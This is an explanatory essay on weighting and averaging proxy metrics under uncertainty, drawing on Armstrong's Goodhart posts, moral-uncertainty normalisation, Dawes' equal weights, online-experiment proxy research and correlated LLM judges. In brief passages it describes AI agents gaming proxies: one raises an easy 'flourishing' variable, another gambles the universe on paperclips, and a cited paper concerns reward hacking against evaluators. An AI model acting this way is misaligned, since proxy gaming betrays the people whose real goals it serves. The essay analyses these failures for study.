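The robot's frontier in *When Goodharting is optimal* is straight except for a small dent, because the robot has to spend a turn in the middle of its track when it crosses from one end to the other. Dividing its time between the ends therefore gives it a slightly lower total than staying at one end. Its credence in the left-hand function is 50.1%, so it stays on the left.

According to Armstrong's earlier argument, even an agent that cares only about the right-hand square would agree to this in advance. The robot has ten turns to spend on the three squares. If it commits to one end, the agent gets 10 or 0 with equal chances, or 5 on average. If it crosses over once, it spends only nine turns on the end squares, so the agent gets about 4.5. Committing is better only because it avoids the turn lost in crossing, so if crossing took no time, the agent would have no reason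 to prefer either policy.

With diminishing returns, the thought experiment and the mixture both favour the balanced point. Suppose happiness and beauty are rival candidates for the true objective, and an agent is equally likely to care only about happiness or only about beauty. It expects about 2.12 from a robot that goes to a corner and 3.32 from one that aims for the balanced point. The thought experiment therefore supports extreme policies only when the frontier is straight or curves inwards, which is also when the mixture recommends them.

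The assumption that both metrics are equally likely to get the higher credence matters more when the credences are further apart. Suppose returns are square-root and the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. If each metric is equally likely to get the 0.9, an agent that cares about only one of them will prefer an even division, which guarantees it 0.71, to the mixture's 99/1 division, which gives it 0.55 on average. But if the credences are accurate, the metric with the 0.9 is the true objective nine times out of ten, and the 99/1 division gives the agent 0.91 on average. The agent's reason to agree to the mixture is therefore that the credences are accurate. When the higher credence is only 50.1%, both assumptions lead to practically the same division, so Armstrong's example doesn't distinguish them.

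Armstrong then makes the rewards diminish, so that after the robot has spent n turns at one end, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He also discounts rewards from later turns. Without a discount there is no best policy, because the robot would have to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right. With one, the best policy visits both ends infinitely often, for any discount rate and any nonzero credence in each function.

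"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. A robot that ignored the walk and the discount would first leave the left-hand square when another turn there had a lower expected value than a first turn on the right. This takes about 3,000 turns at a credence of 0.9 in the left-hand function, and more than 10^42 at 0.99. Diminishing returns this mild prevent an objective from being ignored forever, but they don't guarantee it a reasonable share of turns within a practical period.

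Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain much of people's fear of Goodhart's law. People know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both, but the models they worry about use linear rewards. He proposes building diminishing returns into the candidate functions. One commenter objected that the exact rate may be hard to infer, and that averaging over several possible rates would let the slowest one dominate. A reply suggested rescaling the functions first, which raises the separate problem of making different metrics comparable.

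### Gains and losses from compromise

The frontier also changes if the robot gets new squares. In one version, one square pays 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and another pays the reverse. Both squares lie outside the straight line between the two ends, so the robot should go to one of them whenever its credence in the left-hand function is between 37.5% and 62.5%. It still switches squares when the credence crosses 50%, but the payoff under each function then changes by only 0.2 per turn.

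A compromise can have a much higher expected score than either extreme. Lloyd gives an example in which one option scores 10 under one moral theory and −10 under another, a second option scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 9 under both. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in the two theories, the compromise has an expected score of 9, while the better of the two extremes has 0.2. The compromise remains best until one of the credences exceeds 0.95.

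In Armstrong's other version, the interests conflict on two squares. One scores 1.5 on the left-hand function and −0.1 on the right-hand one, and the other scores the reverse. With 50.1% credence in the left-hand function, the robot goes to the first square, even though this harms the right-hand objective. Suppose the original end squares are still available. The left one scores 1 and 0, so it does no harm, and it isn't wasteful, because no other square is at least as good on both functions. But if the scores are plotted, it lies below the straight line joining the first two squares, so no credences would make the robot choose it.

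Armstrong first described these as cases of positive-sum and negative-sum interaction. He corrected the wording after a commenter pointed out that the harmful square yields 1.4 in total and the compromise square only 1.2. The cases differ in whether the best option for one objective is bad for the other. Armstrong expects this to be more common when objectives are antagonistic than when they merely compete for resources.

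Armstrong warns that on a flat frontier, a small error in the credences can move the outcome from one end to the other. But at a credence of 50.1%, the two harmful squares differ by only about 0.003 per turn in expected reward, so an agent that confuses them loses almost nothing by its own standards. A mistake about the shape of the returns is more serious. Suppose the returns follow a square root and the right weights are equal, so that an even division scores 0.71. An agent that uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.69. An agent that uses 0.51 and 0.49 but believes the returns are linear devotes everything to one metric and scores 0.5.

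### Paperclips and staples

Uncertainty alone may not make an agent cautious, although many people hope it will lead the agent to options that do reasonably well under every candidate objective. In the discussion below *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski gave the example of an AI that assigns 50% credence each to maximising paperclips and maximising staples. It might find an object that serves as both, but such a "stapleclip" might need so much more material that the AI does better to gamble and fill the universe with whichever simple object is more efficient.

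The credences determine how much extra material a stapleclip can use and still be worth making. Suppose a stapleclip counts fully as both a paperclip and a staple but uses k times as much material as either. Making only stapleclips from a given amount of material then scores 1/k under both objectives, while making only paperclips has an expected score equal to the credence in paperclips. At 50% credence, the AI should make stapleclips if k is below 2, and at 60%, if k is below about 1.67. Stapleclips can therefore use somewhat more material and still be the best choice. Demski's point still stands, though, because uncertainty alone doesn't ensure that an efficient stapleclip exists.

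Demski also argued that the agent is guaranteed to give the true objective some consideration only if its weight is more than a half. Suppose every candidate objective runs from 0 to 1 and the true objective has weight w. An option that scores 0 on the true objective can still score 1 − w in the mixture by scoring 1 on all the others. The best option for the true objective scores at least w in the mixture, so the agent is guaranteed to reject the first option only if w exceeds a half. A smaller weight doesn't reserve a share of the resources for the true objective, because weights only set the rate at which the agent trades one objective against another.

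Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.4 and two rivals, with weights of 0.3 each, both benefit from the same spending. With linear returns, the agent spends its whole budget on the rivals. With logarithmic returns, it spends 40% on the true objective. Demski agreed that another assumption is needed but wasn't sure it should be about resources. He suggested looking instead at how the agent arrives at its candidate objectives. If they are all attempts to generalise from the same data, they should have a lot in common, which would make it harder to satisfy most of them while completely failing the true one.

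## How should the weights be set?

In the examples so far, the weights were given. An agent that has to choose them may have no data on its true objective, only its credences and the scores of its options. Or it may sometimes get noisy measurements of the objective, and can then check which metrics have correlated with those measurements.

### Credence times scale

If the metrics are rival candidates for the true objective, the weight on each is the agent's credence in it multiplied by a scale factor that converts the metric's units into a common unit of value. Only the product affects the choice, so multiplying a metric by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its credence by 100. If an agent has 1% credence in one metric and 99% in another, multiplying the first metric's scores by 100 makes the agent act as if its credences were 50.3% and 49.7%. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*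 (2020) gives the example of one moral theory that counts in "utils" and another that counts in "micro-utils". An agent that adds the two without converting the units gives the second theory a million times too much weight.

Moral theories have no shared unit, unlike the supply teacher's two tests, where a point is worth the same on either. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average well-being, and total utilitarianism by the sum. Suppose an agent with 99% credence in the average view can create either one person with a well-being of 10 or a thousand people with a well-being of 1 each. The first option scores 10 on both views. The second scores 1 on the average view and 1,000 on the total view, so its expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The agent therefore chooses the second option, following the view it considers almost certainly false. Armstrong discusses a case of this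 kind in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, then adds a third view that multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. Even a tiny credence in that view is enough for it to dominate.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong points out that the same mistake misdirects an agent's effort. Suppose an hour's work raises one metric by 1 or another by 10, and the agent's credences in them are 0.6 and 0.1. An hour on the first has an expected value of 0.6 and an hour on the second has an expected value of 1, so the agent puts all its effort into the second metric, which is unlikely to be right but easy to raise. For example, making people's lives go well is hard, but increasing a variable called "humans have flourishing lives" may be very easy. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the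 prize. The more candidates the agent considers, the more likely it is that one of them is both easy to raise and not too improbable.

Armstrong proposes normalising the metrics, which means rescaling them before combining them. If the agent assigns a value of 1 to the most it could achieve on each metric in an hour, an hour on the first metric is worth 0.6 and an hour on the second is worth 0.1. He thinks this removes the problem entirely, although each standard method of normalising adds small distortions.

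Normalising does harm, however, if the metrics already have a common unit. Suppose a spelling lesson adds 10 points and an arithmetic lesson adds 2, and a teacher has credence 0.4 that spelling is what matters and 0.6 that arithmetic is. The spelling lesson is worth 4 points in expectation and the arithmetic lesson 1.2. A teacher who first rescales both gains to 1 will compare 0.4 with 0.6, teach arithmetic, and lose 2.8 expected points. When a larger gain in score is proportionally more valuable, effort should go to the metric that is easiest to raise. An agent should therefore normalise only if it doesn't know the exchange rate between the metrics.

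### Range or variance

The simplest method rescales each metric so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. This is range normalisation. Variance normalisation instead divides each metric by its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical option lies from the average. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so equalising one equalises the other.)

These methods can recommend different options. Suppose a charity can fund one of ten projects under an ambiguous will. The founder cared either about whether a project is local or about how many people it helps, but not both, and the trustees think the two readings are equally likely.

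| Project | Local | People helped | Score with range normalisation | Score with variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four local clinics | 1 | 50 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| One local monument | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One distant hospital | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.24 |
| Four distant clinics | 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.12 |

The trustees fund a local clinic under range normalisation and the distant hospital under variance normalisation. The yes-or-no metric has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its best and worst options are 2 standard deviations apart. The number of people helped has a standard deviation of about 22.4, which puts its best and worst options about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Range normalisation treats these gaps as equal, which favours metrics that put every option at one extreme or the other.

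MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider this a serious defect because they think two theories with the same credence should have an equal say in what the agent does. In one of their cases, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as a drop from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Even weighted at 1%, that outweighs the loss of her family, so range normalisation implies that she shouldn't lie. It would imply the same if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

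MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance normalisation. A metric that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so the first argument measures a metric's influence by its distance from the nearest such constant metric. With two options, each metric is a point on a graph whose coordinates are the two scores, and the constant metrics form the diagonal. A metric that scores the options 4 and 1 lies three times as far from the diagonal as one that scores them 3 and 4. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so metrics with equal standard deviations have equal influence. The argument assumes straight-line distance, which they concede isn't obviously the right choice. If distance instead means the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports range normalisation.

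Their second argument for variance normalisation comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how it will divide its credence among the metrics. A tiny increase in its credence in one metric will occasionally change its choice, and the expected benefit, measured by that metric, is the chance of a change times the size of the improvement. Only variance normalisation makes this benefit the same for every metric. If only the chance of changing the choice counts, the argument instead supports equalising each metric's average difference between two options.

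Armstrong, who worked on these methods with the three authors, is less convinced. He objects that variance normalisation depends on how many copies of an option are on the list. Suppose the four local clinics in the table are really one clinic with four possible start dates, and the same is true of the four distant clinics. If the trustees list each clinic once, the standard deviation of people helped rises to 35.4, and the local clinic beats the distant hospital by 1.71 to 1.41. The recommendation changes even though the trustees are choosing between the same projects. Range normalisation recommends a local clinic either way. The trustees could let the four copies share the weight of one project, but they would then have to decide which projects count as copies. Armstrong concludes that the range method, though simplistic, has the best formal properties.

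Several commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed. One pointed out that an agent often can't list all its possible policies, so the best and worst are hard to find, but it can estimate a variance from a sample. Another proposed scaling the theories so that an extra dollar adds the same value under each, because the range depends on extreme possibilities that will probably never arise. He then noticed that a theory with diminishing returns would, in the limit, get no money. The less money it has, the more value an extra dollar adds under it, so its scale is reduced and it gets even less.

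The trustees in the example normalised over the ten projects they were considering. MacAskill and colleagues advise normalising over all the choices an agent might ever face, weighted by how likely the agent originally was to face each one. If the agent normalises only over the current options, every metric counts as much in a trivial decision as in a major one, and the agent can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With proxies, taking the standard deviation over a long record of past options would be a workable approximation.

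"Equal say" is an odd requirement for metrics. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. For an agent with proxies, variance normalisation is best understood as a default when it knows nothing about the exchange rates.

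### Equal weights

Psychologists have tested a very crude version of this default, which expresses every metric in standard deviations and gives them all the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares it with expert judgement and with weights fitted by regression, which finds the weights that best predict the known outcomes. The figures in the last three columns are correlations with the actual outcome.

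| Outcome to predict | Data | Experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the experts each time, and better than fitted weights in the two smaller samples. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per metric before they beat equal weights on new data. The psychiatric study had 78 cases per metric and the study of grades had 9. The study of teachers' ratings had 37, but used only half the students to fit the weights.

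Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights usually make little difference to the ranking. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the ratio of the weights differs by a factor of four. Random weights with only their signs fixed in advance did about as well as models of the experts' judgements.

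The result depends on somebody picking relevant metrics and knowing which direction is good for each. The metrics must also be on a common scale. If admission-test scores run from 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3 to 4, adding them in effect ignores the grades. The metrics also shouldn't be negatively correlated. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to 0.5 when the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, and to zero when it is −0.8.

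The last condition often fails when an agent chooses among its best options, because two metrics are negatively correlated along their Pareto frontier even if they are positively correlated across all the options. Equal weights are therefore good at separating strong options from weak ones, but the choice among the strong ones may still depend heavily on the weights.

Dawes describes how Denver's policymakers in the 1970s couldn't agree on how to weigh three criteria for police bullets: how well a bullet stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Two researchers suggested equal weights and found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury. As Dawes notes, only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, so any weights would have led to one of those eight. Injury and harm to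 bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave two thirds of the total weight to what was practically a single criterion.

### Learning the weights from past experiments

Companies that run online experiments use the term "north star" for the measure of success on which they would like to base their decisions, such as retention over six months. The north star is only a proxy for what the company ultimately wants, but it can stand in for the true objective when the company sets weights. A company that has recorded effects on both the north star and the faster metrics in past experiments can estimate how closely those effects move together instead of guessing.

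Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, consider a new experiment in which the north star isn't available yet. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in that experiment and the true effect on the north star:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the goal metric, "noise" is the variance of the error in the measured effect on the proxy, and "signal" is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. For example, a proxy with r = 0.9 and noise eight times its signal has a quality of 0.30, while one with r = 0.5 and noise a quarter of its signal has a quality of 0.45. The second is better, although it is less closely related to the goal. With sixteen times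 as many users, the noise falls to a sixteenth and the qualities become 0.73 and 0.50, so the first is better.

The weights in a mixture should maximise the same correlation. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as an investor seeking the highest return for a given risk. Each metric corresponds to an asset. Its return is the covariance between the true effects on it and those on the north star (how strongly the two vary together). The risk is the standard deviation of the measured effect on the whole mixture, including noise. Two closely correlated proxies won't both receive large weights, just as an investor gains little by holding large amounts of two shares that rise and fall together. Standard optimisation software solves the problem quickly, and the company can repeat the calculation for every new experiment once it knows the number of users.

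The method was tested on 307 experiments at a recommendation service, using three metrics chosen by experts. The weights were always fitted on some experiments and evaluated on others. The estimated quality was 0.302 for the method's mixture, 0.279 for a mixture with the same weights in every experiment, and 0.258 for the best single metric. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the proxy and the true effect have the same sign in about 60%, 59% and 58% of experiments, respectively. The improvement is small, and 60% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, although many of the errors will occur where the true effect is close to zero and a mistake does little harm.

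*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy and sensitivity as separate objectives. Accuracy is the correlation between a proxy's short-term effects and the long-term effects on the north star. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the proxy shows a statistically significant effect. Among 70 metrics from over 300 experiments at Google, the more sensitive ones tended to be less accurate. The researchers divide the range of possible sensitivities into 14 bands and search for the most accurate mixture within each. The result is a Pareto frontier of mixtures, and people choose one that suits the product. Because the method doesn't add accuracy and sensitivity together, it can also find mixtures where the frontier curves inward, which no weighted sum of the two would select.

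They applied one such mixture to more than 500 experiments over the following six months. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. In the experiments with a significant long-term effect on the north star, the mixture showed a significant effect 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term north star. The mixture never moved in the wrong direction in these experiments, although the researchers have seen this happen in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

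### Blending a proxy with the north star

In Chou's method, the company can already measure the north star during the experiment, though with a lot of noise. The blended score gives the proxy a weight of a and the north star a weight of 1 − a, and the company launches a change if the score is more than z standard errors above zero. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the score, and z sets how strict the test is. With z = 1.645, a change that has no effect on either metric passes the test 5% of the time. Chou looks for the weights with the highest average return, where the return on an experiment is the true effect on the north star if the company launches the change and zero if it doesn't. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

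(Σ_X + (1 + z²)·2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

- X is the pair of true effects of a change, on the proxy and on the north star, and Σ_X is a 2 × 2 table of the variances of these effects across experiments and the covariance between them.
- Ω is a similar table for the differences between individual users. With n users in each group, 2Ω/n describes the noise in the estimated effects.
- Γ lists the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the north star. Its second entry is therefore simply the variance of the north star's true effects.
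- The exponent −1 stands for the inverse of the combined table, as in a regression. The company finally rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

As n grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star. In smaller experiments, the noise term shifts weight towards the metric that is more precise relative to its true effects. The formula multiplies the noise by 1 + z², or about 3.7 at z = 1.645, because a strict test blocks many good changes when the score is noisy. The multiplier would be 1 if the goal were only to predict the effect on the north star. In Chou's baseline simulation with 5,000 users per group, using the larger multiplier raises the proxy's weight from 12% to 37%.

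The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the size of the experiment. Chou also derives the size below which the company has to find the weights numerically.

Chou simulated programmes of 100 experiments, each with between 1,000 and 20,000 users per group, and repeated this 1,000 times. The blend earned more than either metric alone at every group size. The figures below come from Chou's formulas with the baseline settings. The last three columns give the average return as a percentage of what the company would earn if it knew every true effect.

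| Users per group | Weight on the proxy | North star only | Proxy only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 17% | 73% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 46% | 79% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 77% | 80% | 87% |

In small experiments, blending the two metrics gains practically nothing over using the proxy alone. Blending helps most when the metrics are about equally good on their own. The weights don't have to be exact. With 5,000 users, raising the proxy's weight from 37% to 100% loses only 2 percentage points, although lowering it to zero loses 35.

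The percentages in the second column depend on the metrics' units, so they are easy to misread. In these settings, true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star. With 5,000 users, the proxy therefore moves the score more than four times as much as the north star does, even though it has only 37% of the weight.

Relying on the proxy alone also leads to more useless launches. With a test on the north star alone, the company launches 5% of the changes that have no effect on it. With the proxy alone, the rate is about 28% for 1,000 users per group and 45% for 20,000, because a larger experiment detects more real effects on the proxy that do nothing for the north star. With the blend, the rate also starts at about 28%, but it falls to about 21% as the experiment grows. This is still high because Chou's method maximises the average return, and in the model,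 launching a change with no effect doesn't lower that return.

Chou's application at Netflix uses plays as the north star and clicks, an earlier step, as the proxy. The data come from 15 tests with 50 treatment arms (versions of the product that Netflix compared with the existing one). About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Effects on the two metrics had a strong linear relationship.

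At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, the best blend puts 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. At 25 million it puts about 90% on plays, and below about 2 million it puts everything on clicks. At every size in the data, the blend had the highest expected return, followed by clicks alone and then plays alone. But Chou calculated these returns from the fitted model, where the best blend can't do worse than either metric alone because the possible blends include putting all the weight on one metric. A stronger test would compare launches Netflix chose using the blend with launches it chose using clicks alone.

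A good proxy also lets a company run smaller and more numerous experiments. Chou shows that the return per user falls as an experiment grows, provided the launch test isn't extremely strict (z no higher than about 2.41). A company with spare users should therefore start another test once its existing tests are large enough to detect the effects that matter.

### When past experiments mislead

Chou assumes that experiments are independent draws from a single distribution and that true effects are normally distributed around zero. The second assumption seems less important, because the simulations gave similar results with a distribution that produces many more extreme effects. The first implies that the next experiment will resemble the previous ones, so a proxy will keep its past relationship with the north star. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the same assumption and call it strong, though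 they found no significant evidence against it in their data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on estimating long-term effects, calls a similar condition comparability and warns that the old and new data may differ greatly.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought a change rarely has opposite effects in the short run and the long run. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Most exceptions were of a few kinds, such as changes to pricing or content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, for example, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Weights learned from changes to page layout could lead a company to reject such a change.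 The participants also said that the short-run version of the north star is often hard to beat, and that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn good weights.

A large number of experiments can contain little information. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate proxies. A few experiments had much larger effects than the rest, so for the typical proxy the archive held only about as much information as ten experiments. Dawes's rule of thumb would require more than ten to fit the weight of a single metric. The 15 tests at Netflix are also few by this standard, though each measured effects on millions of users and so provides much more information than the data on one of Dawes's students.

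Chou, Tripuraneni and colleagues correct their estimates for noise shared by the proxy and the north star. If the group that sees a change happens to include keener shoppers, both metrics will look better even if the change does nothing. This makes the metrics seem more closely related than they are, so the usual advice is to subtract the shared noise. Provenzano's main finding is that subtracting it can make it harder to tell which proxy is best. Suppose the true covariances of two proxies with the north star are 1.0 and 0.8, and shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The gap between them is 0.8 before the correction and 0.2 after it. Since the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few experiments, the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the proxies equally reliably.

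In simulations based on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected method put pairs of proxies in the right order 82% of the time, and the most thorough correction did so 64% of the time. A mild correction, only for the noise in the proxy itself, reached 85%. Tests on real experiments ranked the methods in almost the same order, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The result depends on the fact that, at Zalando, proxies with more shared noise also tended to be better proxies. If clickbait raised clicks and lowered purchases on a site where people who click more also buy more, the shared noise would be misleading and the company should subtract it. Provenzano ranked single proxies and didn't test the full model of Tripuraneni and colleagues, but that model's weights depend on the same covariances, so a small archive is a problem for it too.

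Companies can check whether the old relationships between the proxies and the north star still hold. Zito and colleagues refit their weights every five to six months, and they recommend keeping a group of users who receive none of the changes launched because of the proxy. If the north star is no higher among other users than in this group, the launches haven't produced the improvement the proxy predicted.

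## Does averaging proxies cancel their errors?

Averaging the readings of three bathroom scales helps if their errors are independent. If all three scales stand on the same thick carpet, they may all read too low, and then their average will be too low as well.

To see how much averaging can achieve, suppose that every proxy measures the same true value V with some error:

mj = V + ej

The errors are zero on average, have standard deviation σ and don't depend on V. Any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of k proxies is V plus the average error. To find the variance of the average error, add up the covariances of all pairs of errors, including each error with itself, and divide by k². Each of the k errors contributes σ² when paired with itself, and each of the k(k − 1) pairs of different errors contributes ρσ². Hence

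variance of the average error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/k, which approaches zero as the agent adds proxies. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the private part, reducing its variance by two thirds with three proxies and by nine tenths with ten.

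Averaging a language model's gradings of an answer has similar diminishing returns. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that averaging three gradings of the same answer gave about 70% of the total gain in accuracy from averaging.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest average proxy score. True values and each proxy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest true value is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the average error has variance s², the agent's pick has an expected true value 3.24/√(1 + s²) above the mean.

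| Proxies | Variance of the average error | Expected score of the pick | Expected true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.13 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| Perfect measurement | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Averaging four independent proxies recovers almost two thirds of what the agent loses by using a single proxy, but averaging four correlated ones recovers only about a quarter. In general, k proxies with correlation ρ are as useful as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of proxies with a correlation of 0.5 is only as useful as two independent ones.

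Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related limit that doesn't require the true values to be normally distributed. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the pick from K candidates exceeds its true value by at most s·√(2 ln K) on average. The pick's true value falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount on average. For a single proxy and 1,000 candidates, the limit on the excess is 3.72, while the average excess in the example was 2.29. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

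Averaging equally accurate proxies never increases the variance of the error, but adding a much worse proxy can. If two proxies have independent errors, their plain average is worse than the better one alone when the other's error variance is more than three times as large. Weighting each proxy in proportion to one divided by its error variance avoids this, and is the best weighting when errors are independent. Positive correlation between the errors further reduces the best weight on the worse proxy. If the worse proxy's errors have twice the standard deviation of the better one's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, its best weight is zero. Above 0.5 the best weight is negative, because the worse proxy then tends to err in the same direction as the better one but by more, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the better one's error.

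### Agreement between proxies

Proxies can agree closely because their errors are correlated, so agreement alone is not a good reason to trust their average. Afrin and Shihab's formulas imply that the expected variance among the scores of one candidate is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. In the example, this is 0.75 for four independent proxies and 0.375 for four correlated ones, even though the average of the correlated proxies is less accurate.

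An agent can't detect shared errors from the scores alone. Someone who steps on three scales in heavy boots will get three readings that agree, but those readings don't show how much of the weight comes from the boots. If the person wears the boots every day, the added weight is constant and doesn't affect comparisons between days, but if they wear them only on cold days, they will seem heavier in winter. Afrin and Shihab draw the same distinction for AI judges. A constant error shared by all candidates cancels when the agent compares them, while a shared error that varies between candidates can change the winner. To detect the varying error, the agent needs an outside measurement or further assumptions.

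The outside measurement usually has errors too, and these make the proxies' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose several proxies have independent errors with variance 1, and the agent estimates each error by subtracting a reference score whose own error also has variance 1. Each estimated error has variance 2, and any two have covariance 1, so they appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references with independent errors. The agent estimates the proxies' errors once with each reference, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, in which the references' errors cancel.

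*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI judges share errors. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6.

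On 1,000 questions, the majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had the same individual error rates but made independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. The fact that some questions are hard for every model explained only a small part of the shortfall.

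On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison favours the single model, because someone choosing a judge in advance might not know which is best. Kohli also tried established alternatives to the panel's voting rule, but they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they had access to the correct answers.

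According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the most capable judge models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, these models had an average error correlation of 0.42 across different providers. Different versions of Google's Gemini had almost the same correlation with each other, 0.40, so using different providers did little to reduce it.

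Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six of the most capable ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the panel with the most independent evidence didn't always have the most accurate majority vote. This fits the error model, because a less accurate judge can add new information and still warrant less than equal weight.

### Rare but very large errors

When errors are normally distributed, large ones are extremely rare. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Under a power law, by contrast, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times as rare. Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

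*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens as an agent keeps a smaller and smaller top-scoring fraction of its options. The results below assume errors are independent of the true value.

| True values | Errors | True value of the selected options as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
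| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |

The values in the third row fall because the very highest scores go disproportionately to bad options. An option with a low true value needs a larger error to get a high score. Under a power law, errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold, so bad options that reach a high score tend to overshoot it by more than good ones do.

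For bounded true values and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive when the agent keeps less than a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the options, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this fraction is 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the agent would need a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. They suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users may often produce heavy-tailed errors, but call the simulation suggestive, not compelling, evidence.

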